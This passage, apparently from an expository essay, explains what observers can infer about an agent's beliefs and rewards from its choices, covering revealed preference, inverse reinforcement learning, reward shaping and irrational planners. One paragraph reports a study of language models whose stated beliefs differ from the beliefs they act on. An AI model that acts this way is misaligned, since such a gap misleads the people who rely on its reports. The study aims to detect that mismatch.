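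This method still assumes that if he recovers, she doesn't mind whether he had the drug. The observer cannot test this assumption from her choices, and it would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. But Tsakas argues that it is easier to defend, because the observer can look for a suitable proxy after learning what the agent cares about. If there is no trial, the proxy might be whether a doctor who predicted recovery is an expert or a charlatan. The calculation also assumes that she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, though Tsakas describes how to correct for known departures from them.

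An observer who knows her belief can work out how much more she values money if her husband recovers. Tsakas uses these utilities to define what it means for her to prefer one state to another. Such a definition needs a convention for where to set zero utility in each state, because adding a constant to all her utilities in one state changes the value of every act by the same amount and so doesn't affect her choices.

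It would be simpler to ask the agent what it believes, if its answer is the belief it acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a condition that can expose a mismatch between what language models say they believe and the beliefs they act on. If an agent acts on the belief it states, it should take each action with the same probability in any two situations where it states the same belief. This holds even for agents that overweight small probabilities or are especially averse to losses, provided that the situation affects how they value an action only through what they believe.

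### When a belief and a goal can trade places

Rescaling utilities changes how much an agent wants something, but in other cases the observer cannot even tell whether the agent wants it. In the last round of a poker game, Alice holds four tens and can only call or fold. Her hand loses only if Bob has the two cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has raised and has played the hand with great confidence. Alice may think it very unlikely that he has those cards, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he does. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win so that he will be in a good mood.

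| | She thinks her hand is better | She thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to win | Calls | Folds |
| She wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

If Alice calls, the observer can eliminate two of the four combinations, but both beliefs and both goals remain possible.

More evidence of the same kind may not help. Alice might have played earlier hands to win because Bob would enjoy beating a strong opponent at the end. A side bet would show that she likes money, but not whether she wants to take this pot from Bob. She also has reasons to lie if asked, since people tend to be guarded about attraction and poker strategy. If she could raise as well as call or fold, her choice would be more informative, but it would also depend on how she expects Bob to respond.

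If the observer assumes that Alice judges the odds correctly, a call suggests that she wants to win, because the cards that beat her are rare. Econometricians often make this assumption, called rational expectations, when they study sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust explain why they need an assumption of this kind. With 10 states and 3 actions, a policy contains only 20 independent numbers, but the agent's beliefs about where each action leads contain 300 probabilities, and its rewards are unknown too.

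The opposite approach is to assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that treats the server's reward as 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could use the directions players chose to infer how they thought each direction would affect their chances of winning.

### A known goal and a hidden world model

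In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can predict about an agent whose goal is known but whose beliefs can take almost any form. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world. This *world model* has an equation for each variable that computes its value from its causes and from hidden chance factors. The agent can use the model to predict what would happen if someone intervened and fixed a variable at a new value. It takes the decision that has the highest expected utility Y according to its model, where Y is between 0 and 1.

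The observer can measure Y and sees how often each combination of the observed variables occurs after each decision. Bellot and colleagues, who work at the AI company Google DeepMind, also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the right frequencies for the environment in which the observer has watched it. The observer does not know the equations that produce those frequencies. After an intervention, the agent is

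- *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because it would not be the best under any world model that fits the data;
- *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

Their main example is an AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Let Y be 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and let Z be the patient's blood pressure, also coded as 0 or 1. A hospital wants to use the system on patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table shows five equally common types of patient and two world models the system might have. Each pair of numbers gives Y under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1.

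| Patient type | Usual Z | Y at usual Z | Model A, Z fixed at 1 | Model B, Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the second drug, both models give the same results and the system chooses treatment 1. With the second drug, the system will choose treatment 1 if it has model A and treatment 0 if it has model B. The models differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is normally 0, so nobody has seen how these types fare when their blood pressure is 1.

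The observer can still put limits on how much the system prefers one treatment to the other. For the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already 1, the second drug changes nothing. In this group, treatment 1 helps patients who make up 0.4 of the total and treatment 0 helps 0.2, so treatment 1 has a known advantage of 0.2. The other 60% could all do well under treatment 0 and badly under treatment 1, which would lower that advantage to 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, or they could all do the reverse, which would raise it to 0.8. Treatment 1's advantage is therefore at least −0.4, and treatment 0's is at least −0.8. Both limits are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment, and the system is not even weakly predictable.

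Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this calculation. Let Pᵢ(z) be how often Z has the value z when the agent takes decision i, and Eᵢ[Y | z] the average of Y in those cases. If an intervention fixes Z at z, the observer can rule out decision j exactly when some other decision i satisfies

Eᵢ[Y | z]·Pᵢ(z) > Eⱼ[Y | z]·Pⱼ(z) + 1 − Pⱼ(z).

The left side is calculated as if decision i gave Y = 0 in every case the observer has not seen, and the right side as if decision j gave Y = 1 in all such cases. If no pair of decisions satisfies the inequality, then for any two decisions the data fit one world model in which the first is better and another in which the second is better. If the agent sees some context c before deciding, only cases with that context count as known, and the theorem divides each side by P(c, z) + 1 − P(z) for that side's decision. Strong predictability requires a single decision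 i that satisfies the inequality against every alternative.

Predictions are therefore better when the new conditions resemble familiar ones. Suppose 90% of patients already had Z = 1 and the treatments worked as well among them as before. Treatment 1 would have a known advantage of 0.45, and the unseen cases could reduce it by at most 0.1, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no past behaviour can rule out any decision if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what. Observing the agent in several environments tightens the limits, and allowing for errors in its model loosens them. If the model's frequencies can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the limits of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88.

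These limits also assume that the observer knows what the agent wants. Suppose the system is instead pursuing another measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when Y is good. The limits are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the relation between the two measures is unknown, both limits are −1, and the observer can learn nothing about the new patients from past behaviour. So if the system gives treatment 0 to patients on the second drug, the observer could explain this by either a different goal or model B.

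### Extracting a world model from many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes three of the same researchers, seems to suggest the opposite. It proves that an observer can extract an accurate model of the environment from the policy of any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals.

In this setting, an agent accepts goals from the observer. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The observer wants to know the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′.

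To find out, the observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It must go to s and take action a, again and again, and end up with s′ either at most r times or more than r times. Suppose there are 10 attempts and P is 0.3. The chance of at most two successes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. When r is 2, a perfect agent will therefore aim for more than r successes, and when r is 3 it will aim for at most r. By raising r and watching where the agent switches, the observer learns that P is close to 0.3. For an agent that is not perfect, the error in the estimate is at most

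√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, this comes to about 0.075. Goals that the agent must achieve in the next step don't help, since Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at all of them without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models extracted from these agents still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

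The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Richens and colleagues assume a finite environment that the agent can see in full, whose probabilities never change, and in which every state is reachable from every other. The observer also knows the agent's goal and can change it. Bellot and colleagues study an agent with a single goal, hidden causes and a changing environment. Even a perfect extraction would not have helped in the medical example, because it returns the probabilities of what follows each decision, and models A and B agree on all of them. Richens and colleagues make the general point that pursuing new goals in a familiar environment requires less knowledge than adapting to a changed one, since an agent can know exactly how two variables change together without knowing which causes which.

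Extraction works in the opposite direction from inverse reinforcement learning, since it starts from the goal and finds the beliefs. It could still be a useful first step toward inferring preferences. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own world model, the method recovers that model, even if the model is false. An observer could then use these beliefs to interpret what the agent does when nobody has assigned it a goal, provided that the beliefs stay the same. This would not work for Alice, because she cannot be relied on to adopt whatever goal the observer names. The method may also miss some of what an agent knows if the agent plans badly.

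### Recording the true state

An agent's beliefs depend partly on what it has chosen to examine. Suppose half of a factory's machines are sound and half are faulty, and an inspector approves 60% of them. The inspector could have approved that share by examining the machines with some care or by choosing at random. An observer who also records which machines were faulty can distinguish these cases. An inspector who approves at random approves sound and faulty machines equally often, while a more careful one might approve 80% of the sound machines and 40% of the faulty ones. Economists call records that give the probability of each action in each true state *state-dependent stochastic choice data*.

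These data also limit what the inspector's utilities can be. Two thirds of the machines the careful inspector approves are sound, as are one quarter of those the inspector rejects. Let g be the gain from approving a sound machine rather than rejecting it, and l the loss from approving a faulty one. If the inspector acts sensibly on whatever the examination revealed, approving must be worthwhile on average when two thirds of the machines are sound, so ⅔g ≥ ⅓l. Rejecting must be worthwhile when only a quarter are sound, so ¼g ≤ ¾l. Therefore l is between ⅓g and 2g. The observer can conclude this without knowing what the inspector examined, as long as the inspector knows that half the machines are faulty.

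*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) uses data of this kind to test whether apparent mistakes could result from a rational trade-off between the benefits of information and the cost of getting it. One of the test's two parts is the condition just applied to the inspector, that the agent could not have done better by systematically switching from one action to another. If the observer knew that the loss from approving a faulty machine was three times the gain from approving a sound one, the inspector would fail this condition, and rational inattention could not explain the failure.

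The other part compares decisions with different stakes. Suppose someone answers correctly 80% of the time when a correct answer is worth $1, but only 70% of the time when it is worth $10. Swapping the two levels of attention would raise the expected total from $7.80 to $8.70 at no extra cost, so no cost of attention can make this behaviour optimal. If the accuracy is instead 70% for $1 and 80% for $10, the behaviour passes. The extra ten percentage points of accuracy add $0.10 to the expected reward at the low stake and $1 at the high stake. The person made the extra effort only at the high stake, so its cost is between those two amounts. Choices can therefore narrow down the cost of attention without determining it exactly. In a 2014 version of the paper, Caplin and Dean also reported an experiment in which people, in simple cases, adjusted their attention as the theory requires.

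### Options the agent overlooked

An agent can also fail to notice some of its options. The ranking theorem assumes that the agent considers the whole menu, but *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) cites extensive evidence from marketing and psychology that shoppers consider only some of the brands on sale. In the paper's model, the agent has a strict ranking and chooses the best option it notices.

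Without a restriction on what the agent notices, this model would fit any choices, because the agent might notice only the option it chooses. The model therefore requires attention to be a *filter*, meaning that if the agent does not notice an option, removing that option from the menu does not change which others it notices. For example, a shopper who overlooks a brand will notice the same other brands if the shop stops stocking it.

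This requirement gives a new way to infer preferences. Suppose the agent chooses *a* from a menu, but chooses something else once the observer removes another option, *b*. If the agent had overlooked *b*, it would have noticed the same options as before and chosen *a* again. So it must have noticed *b*, and since it chose *a*, it prefers *a* to *b*.

The friend who takes y from {x, y, z} and x from {x, y} fits this model. Removing z changes the friend's choice, so the friend noticed z and y ≻ z. The comparison between x and y remains open. The friend may prefer x and have overlooked it among the three options, or may prefer y and have overlooked it when only x and y were there. Three of the six strict rankings are left:

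- x ≻ y ≻ z
- y ≻ x ≻ z
- y ≻ z ≻ x

One more choice, from {y, z}, could settle whether x or y is better. If the friend takes z, then removing x from the full menu also changes the choice, so the friend noticed x there and prefers y to it. If the friend takes y, the choices can never show which of x and y is better. Someone buying the present at this stage knows only that y is a better gift than z.

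The model achieves this by ruling out much less. All 24 ways to choose from the menus formed from {x, y, z} fit it, not just the six that come from a ranking. A violation can occur only with at least four options, when the inferred preferences form a cycle. Oddly, an observer using the model learns nothing about the preferences of an agent whose choices are perfectly consistent. If an agent always takes the highest option in the ranking x ≻ y ≻ z, removing an option it did not take never changes its choice, and an agent with any other ranking would behave the same way if it noticed only the option this one takes from each menu.

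A reversal can also have nothing to do with attention. Suppose the modest guest, who will not choose the largest piece of cake on offer, would enjoy that piece most. From a large, a medium and a small piece, she takes the medium one. Without the large piece, she takes the small one. The attention model fits these choices but wrongly implies that she prefers the medium piece to the large one. An observer who also tracked her eye movements could discover the error. If she looked at every piece both times, no ranking combined with inattention can explain why she chose medium over small once and small over medium the other time.

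## Behaviour over time and the reward functions that fit it

When choices come in sequences, an agent may take an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. A driver who turns onto a slow road may like the road or may be using it to reach a faster one. The driver's behaviour depends only on the sum of the immediate reward from taking the road and the value of what it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe separating the two as the fundamental challenge of the field.

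Let V(s) be the discounted total of rewards that an agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible. Taking action a in state s is then worth

Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′),

where s′ is the next state, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the step, and the average runs over the states the action may lead to. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest Q.

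Suppose an agent is in one of two states, A or B, and at each step can stay or cross to the other. It gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends in B and 0 for any other step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that goes to B at once and stays gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If its first step ends in A and it then goes to B and stays, it gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. A rational agent therefore goes to B at once and stays. An observer who sees this behaviour wants to recover the rewards.

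### Why zero reward fits every policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They gave each state its own reward, which the agent collects for every step it spends there. Let R be the list of these rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject, presents the result, the policy is optimal if and only if

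(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every alternative action a. P₁ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, Pₐ contains those under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists what each state is worth to an agent that follows the policy. The condition therefore says that the agent can never gain by deviating for one step.

In the example, R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two states. Under the observed policy, B is worth 10R(B) and A is worth R(A) + 9R(B). The agent can't gain by going to A as long as 10R(B) ≥ R(A) + 9R(B), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). The identified set of pairs (R(A), R(B)) contains (0, 1), but also (−5, 3) and (0, 0).

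A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy then has a total of 0. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. They also limited the size of each reward and subtracted a penalty for large ones. If rewards in the example must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives −1 for A and 1 for B when the penalty's weight is below 2, and 0 for both when it is above 2. The observer chooses that weight, so the behaviour does not determine which answer the rule gives. Later algorithms return the whole feasible set, or a probability distribution over reward functions.

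Rewards that depend on actions as well as states can explain even more behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any environment, any policy is optimal under some reward function. One such function gives a reward of 0 for every action the policy sometimes takes and −1 for every action it never takes. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, it is the only optimal policy under these rewards. No policy in a single environment can therefore show that an agent with unrestricted rewards is not maximising anything, whereas a shopper's choices can show this by violating the weak axiom. This is because each state is a separate menu and, as with options labelled with their menus, an action can have a different value in each one. Restricting the rewards to states makes the model a little more informative. For example, an agent that crosses back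 and forth between A and B forever can be optimal only if R(A) = R(B).

### Potential shaping

Zero reward is an extreme case, and an observer might hope to exclude it by assuming that the agent wants something. But many other reward functions also produce the same behaviour. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its *potential*, and change the reward for every step from s to s′ by adding

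γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole course of behaviour that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, these additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and later terms cancel in the same way. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. The total therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so the change gives it no reason to act differently.

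In the two-state example, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Step | Original reward | Added | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B to B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Under the original rewards, the agent benefits from every step it spends in B. Under the shaped rewards, it gains a lot by arriving in B, gains nothing by staying and loses a lot by leaving. The two sets of rewards lead to the same behaviour, although they seem to describe different desires. An agent that starts in B and stays gets 10 under the original rewards and 0 under the shaped ones. If it leaves, comes straight back and then stays, it gets 9 under the original rewards and −1 under the shaped ones, which is 1 less in both cases.

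Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced this transformation in 1999 to help programs learn, since extra rewards along the way can guide a program without changing which policy is best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they also proved that shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. In a particular environment, other changes can preserve it too. One of them, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, applies to steps with uncertain results. If an action leads to state C or state D with equal probability, rewards of 4 for C and 0 for D have the same average as 2 and 2, or as −96 and 100. An agent that maximises its average total reward will behave the same way in each case.

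### What each kind of data leaves open

Observers may have data other than demonstrations. In a common method of training AI systems, a person watches two examples of behaviour and says which is better. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward function leave each kind of data unchanged, assuming unlimited data. Below, a *trajectory* is an endless course of behaviour from a possible starting state, and a *fragment* is a finite piece of behaviour that may begin anywhere. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Boltzmann rule, and "noiseless" ones are always correct.

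| Data | Reward changes that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| All the actions a perfectly rational agent is willing to take in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Shaping; S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; changes to steps the agent can never reach |
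| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Multiplication by a positive number; changes to impossible steps; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; multiplication by a positive number; changes to unreachable steps; in some environments, more |
| Comparisons of lotteries over trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; multiplication by a positive number; changes to unreachable steps |

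The result for perfectly rational agents assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least occasionally, so any action it never takes must be suboptimal. This rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, unless the agent sometimes takes every available action. Skalse and colleagues accept that the assumption may be demanding. If it is false, the observer will mistake some optimal actions for suboptimal ones, but not the reverse.

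A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). With β = 1, the agent in the example goes to B 73% of the time from either state, because going to B is worth 1 more than going to A. The shaped rewards give the same 73%. Doubling either the rewards or β would raise the figure to 88%, so an observer can infer the scale of the rewards only by assuming a value for β. Zero reward can be ruled out here, because it would make the agent go to A and B equally often. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* made this point in 2021 against the common belief that constant rewards can always explain behaviour.

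Comparisons can distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones. A judge who compares one step of staying in B with no steps at all will prefer the step under the original rewards and be indifferent under the shaped ones. Comparing whole trajectories helps only if the agent can start in either state. Under the original rewards, going from A to B and staying there totals 10, and so does starting in B and staying there. Under the shaped rewards, the totals are 10 and 0. If every trajectory starts in A, each has the same total under both reward functions, so comparing whole trajectories or lotteries over them cannot distinguish the two.

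Noisy judgements can contain more information than perfect ones. If a judge follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and prefers a step to no step 73% of the time, the step's reward is about 1, because the reward equals ln(p/(1 − p)) when the judge prefers the step with probability p. A perfect judge would prefer it every time, which shows only that the reward is positive. But this estimate depends on the form of the noise. A judge with β = 2 would give the same 73% for a reward of 0.5, and people may not follow the Boltzmann rule at all.

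How much a perfect judge's comparisons reveal about rewards depends on the environment. Suppose two actions are always available, with rewards 1 and 1.9. With γ = 0.9, taking the first action twice gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second once. A perfect judge will call these equal, and the tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. But if the agent acts only once, the judge's comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards. As with the agents whose utilities were 10, 9, 0 and 10, 1, 0, the order is not enough to determine whether a sure thing is better than a gamble, but comparisons of lotteries would be.

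### Ordering the sources

Some of these kinds of data make others redundant. Skalse and colleagues call source X no more ambiguous than source Y if any two reward functions that give the same data from X also give the same data from Y. Someone with all the data from X could then compute all the data from Y. Four kinds of data, in order of increasing ambiguity, are noisy comparisons of fragments, noisy comparisons of trajectories, comparisons of lotteries over trajectories, and the trajectories of a perfectly rational agent, which are among the most ambiguous data.

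The order is only partial. Comparisons of lotteries do not show the scale of the rewards, but they can show how the reward for a step depends on where it leads. The trajectories of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β show the scale but not this dependence. Skalse and colleagues prove that when each of two sources provides information the other lacks, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. They add that most sources have similar gaps when the environment stays the same, so collecting several kinds of data in one environment may help less than expected.

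The same ordering shows when ambiguity doesn't matter. If the observer wants only an optimal policy for the environment where the data came from, almost every source is good enough. The exception is noiseless comparisons, because a ranking alone is not enough to identify an optimal policy when actions have uncertain results.

### When the dynamics change

Two reward functions with the same optimal behaviour in one environment can have opposite optimal behaviour in another. For example, the action that leads to C or D with equal probability has an average reward of 2. If x is the reward for C and y the reward for D, the observer knows only that x + y = 4. When the probability of reaching C rises to 60%, the average reward becomes 0.6x + 0.4y, or 0.2x + 1.6. The pairs x = 492, y = −488 and x = −508, y = 512 both fit the old data perfectly, but the action's average reward is now 100 with the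 first pair and −100 with the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the data do not rule out S′-redistribution, then for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, however slightly, the inferred average reward in the new environment could be any number. The result applies to anything that can be computed from Q, including the policies of perfectly rational and Boltzmann-rational agents.

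The observer could avoid this problem by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. This rules out S′-redistribution but makes shaping more dangerous. In the two-state example, the shaped rewards would give 10 for trying to cross from A to B, whether or not the attempt succeeds. This makes no difference as long as crossing always works. Suppose crossing from A to B starts to fail half the time, while crossing back remains reliable. An agent with the shaped rewards should now leave B whenever it gets there, since it receives 10 for every attempt to return and needs more attempts than before. Starting from B, this policy is worth about 24, while staying there is worth 0. An agent with the original rewards, also attached to actions, should still stay in B. An observer who had inferred the shaped rewards would predict the wrong behaviour, although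 those rewards had fitted every earlier observation.

If the shaped rewards depend on the result of each step, they remain harmless here, because the agent gets 10 only when it reaches B. The observer therefore has to know what the agent's rewards depend on, which is again the problem of describing options. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) conclude in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that an observer with no further information needs a separate rule for choosing among the policies that are optimal under the feasible rewards.

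### Getting closer to a single reward function

Cao and colleagues show exactly what is missing. They study an agent that gets a bonus for being unpredictable in addition to its rewards. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure that is highest when all actions are equally likely. Such an agent also chooses by an exponential rule, though it takes its own future randomness into account. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any numbers v(s), exactly one reward function produces π and makes v(s) the value of each state, bonuses included:

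f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v(s′)).

The observer can therefore choose the values freely and calculate rewards to match. With λ = 1, the 73% policy gives the original rewards if v is 13.1 in both states, and the shaped ones if v is 13.1 in A and 3.1 in B. In general, n states and k actions make nk unknown rewards, but the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n numbers are always missing, one per state. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular algorithms fill this gap by tacitly assuming that the agent is myopic, looking only at the immediate reward.

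A second environment can supply the missing numbers. Suppose the observer also watches a less patient agent, with γ = 0.5, that has the same rewards. If these are the original rewards, it still goes to B 73% of the time. If they are the shaped rewards, it goes to B 99.3% of the time, because it cares more about the 10 it gets for arriving and less about what follows. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, determine the reward function up to an added constant if the environments differ enough in how actions affect the future. Their exact condition is that

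w(s) − γ × (the average of w(s′)) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × (the average of w̃(s′))

can hold for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is the same in every state. The two sides use the discount factors and transition probabilities of the two environments. Adding a constant to all rewards never changes behaviour, so no set of observed policies could remove that last uncertainty. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about the constant and extends the analysis to three environments.

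Data from two environments can also show that the model is wrong. Any policy with positive probabilities fits some reward function in one environment, but the policies from two environments may have no reward function in common. The result assumes that the rewards are the same in both environments, which is more plausible for one driver before and after a road closes than for two people who differ in patience.

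In practice, the environments also have to differ enough for the observer to detect the effect on the agent's choices. If the second agent had γ = 0.89, the shaped rewards would make it go to B 75% of the time instead of 73%, and the observer would need thousands of choices to notice. An observer learns even less from a perfectly rational agent. According to Cao and colleagues, earlier work showed that an observer who chooses a suitable series of environments for such an agent can infer rewards that depend only on the state, but not their scale.

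The observer usually has to know the discount factor too. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, for any reward function and discount factor, one can switch to any other discount factor and keep the same optimal policies by changing the reward function. If each state has its own reward, an agent with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0 for state A and 1 for state B values them at 9 and 10, and so does an agent with γ = 0.5 and rewards of 4 and 5.

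A deadline can take the place of a second environment. The shaping terms cancel only because the last one shrinks to zero over an endless future. With one step left and no reward for the final state, an agent with λ = 1 still goes from A to B 73% of the time under the original rewards, and 99.995% of the time under the shaped ones. Cao and colleagues prove that watching behaviour change as a deadline approaches can determine the rewards up to a constant if the rewards don't vary over time, the observer knows the reward for the final state, and the agent has enough different ways of moving through the environment. In the two-state example, a deadline two steps away is enough.

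The remaining approach requires knowing the reward for one action in every state, which supplies exactly the n missing numbers. If leaving B is known to have a reward of zero, the shaped rewards are impossible. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, suggest that an outside option, such as not taking part, might reasonably have a reward of zero. But if zero is only a convenient assumption, the method still returns a single reward function, and it may be the wrong one. For example, an agent with the shaped rewards would appear to have the original ones.

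An observer can compare policies in the same environment without such an assumption. Van der Laan and colleagues show that using log π(a|s) as the reward still gives the correct answer for how much better one policy is than another for the agent. In the example, this reward is about −0.31 for going to B and −1.31 for going to A. Staying in B forever is then worth 1 more than leaving and coming straight back, just as it is under the original and shaped rewards.

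### The same results in econometrics

A perfectly rational agent would usually take the same action every time it was in a given state, but real people vary. Rawat and Rust explain how econometricians model this variation with *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which the agent always chooses the best action but the observer sees only part of what the agent sees. Each action has a private advantage or drawback that changes from one occasion to the next, such as a worker's mood on a particular morning. If these advantages and drawbacks are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices have exactly the exponential probabilities that machine-learning researchers get from the entropy bonus.

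Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, with matching units, the two models give the same Q, policy and distribution of data. Results in one field about which rewards an observer can infer therefore also hold in the other. For example, fixing the reward of a reference action has long been standard practice in econometrics.

Since the data are the same, they cannot show why the agent in the example goes to A 27% of the time. It may have had a good private reason on each occasion, or it may like variety. Someone who takes the choices of A to be a Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes would want to help it choose B more often. If the econometric model is right, that help would make the agent worse off.

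### Agents that change their minds

All these results assume that the agent discounts exponentially, with the same γ for every step of delay. Behavioural research suggests that people are often closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight such as 1/(1 + t). These weights (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, ...) fall steeply at first and slowly later.

Suppose an agent values a reward by dividing it by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. In two steps the agent will reach a fork, where it can take 10 at once or 14 one step later. Now, 10 is worth 10/3, or 3.3, and 14 is worth 14/4, or 3.5, so it plans to wait. At the fork, 10 is worth 10 and 14 is worth 7, so it takes the 10. An exponential discounter with discount factor γ never reverses its plans like this, because it compares 10 with 14γ at both times.

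This adds a new kind of ambiguity. If the later reward were 12 instead of 14, the agent would still take the 10 at the fork, but it would have planned to do so from the start, since 12/4 is less than 10/3. An observer who knows the form of the discounting but sees only the choice at the fork can't tell whether the later reward is 12 or 14, or which plan was best by the agent's earlier standards. More generally, Skalse and Abate proved in 2025 that when an agent does not discount exponentially, inverse reinforcement learning usually cannot recover enough about the reward function to identify the right optimal policy, even in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

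With hyperbolic discounting, potential shaping can also change what the agent does, because the shaping terms cancel only if each step of delay reduces the weight by the same factor γ. The set of rewards that fit the agent's behaviour therefore differs from the exponential case, and an observer can't correct for hyperbolic discounting by changing γ in the exponential results.

The observer can learn more by offering the agent, before it reaches the fork, a binding commitment to wait. An agent that foresees its change of mind will accept if the later reward is 14 and refuse if it is 12. An agent that does not foresee the change may see no point in committing, so its refusal would not show which reward it expects.

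## Agents whose errors are unknown

An observer who knows that an agent discounts hyperbolically can allow for it, but usually the observer doesn't know what mistakes the agent makes. People forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs, and many of these errors follow patterns that a model of random noise leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn about an agent's rewards from its behaviour without assuming anything about how rational the agent is.

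### Many explanations for every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and a *planner* p, which, like a behavioural model, turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases, and the person's policy is p(R). To rule out a lack of data as the problem, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. The observer only has to split this policy into a planner and a reward function, and any pair that produces the policy fits.

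Suppose a beginner at chess keeps leaving her queen where her opponent can take it. The natural explanation is that she wants to win and overlooks threats, but these explanations fit her moves equally well:

- *A perfect planner rewarded for exactly this policy.* She gets 1 for each move she makes, would get 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest reward.
- *A perfectly perverse planner with the opposite reward.* She gets −1 for each move she makes, would get 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest reward.
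- *A planner that ignores rewards.* She would make the same moves whatever she wanted, so her reward could be zero everywhere.
- *The natural explanation with both parts reversed.* She wants to lose, but she always does what a careless player who wanted to win would do.

A planner that ignores rewards produces the same policy under every reward function, so an observer who does not know the planner cannot rule out any reward function from the policy alone. Watching the agent in a second environment would not help, although it can when the observer knows the planner. If the observer also watched the beginner play draughts, each of these explanations could account for those moves too.

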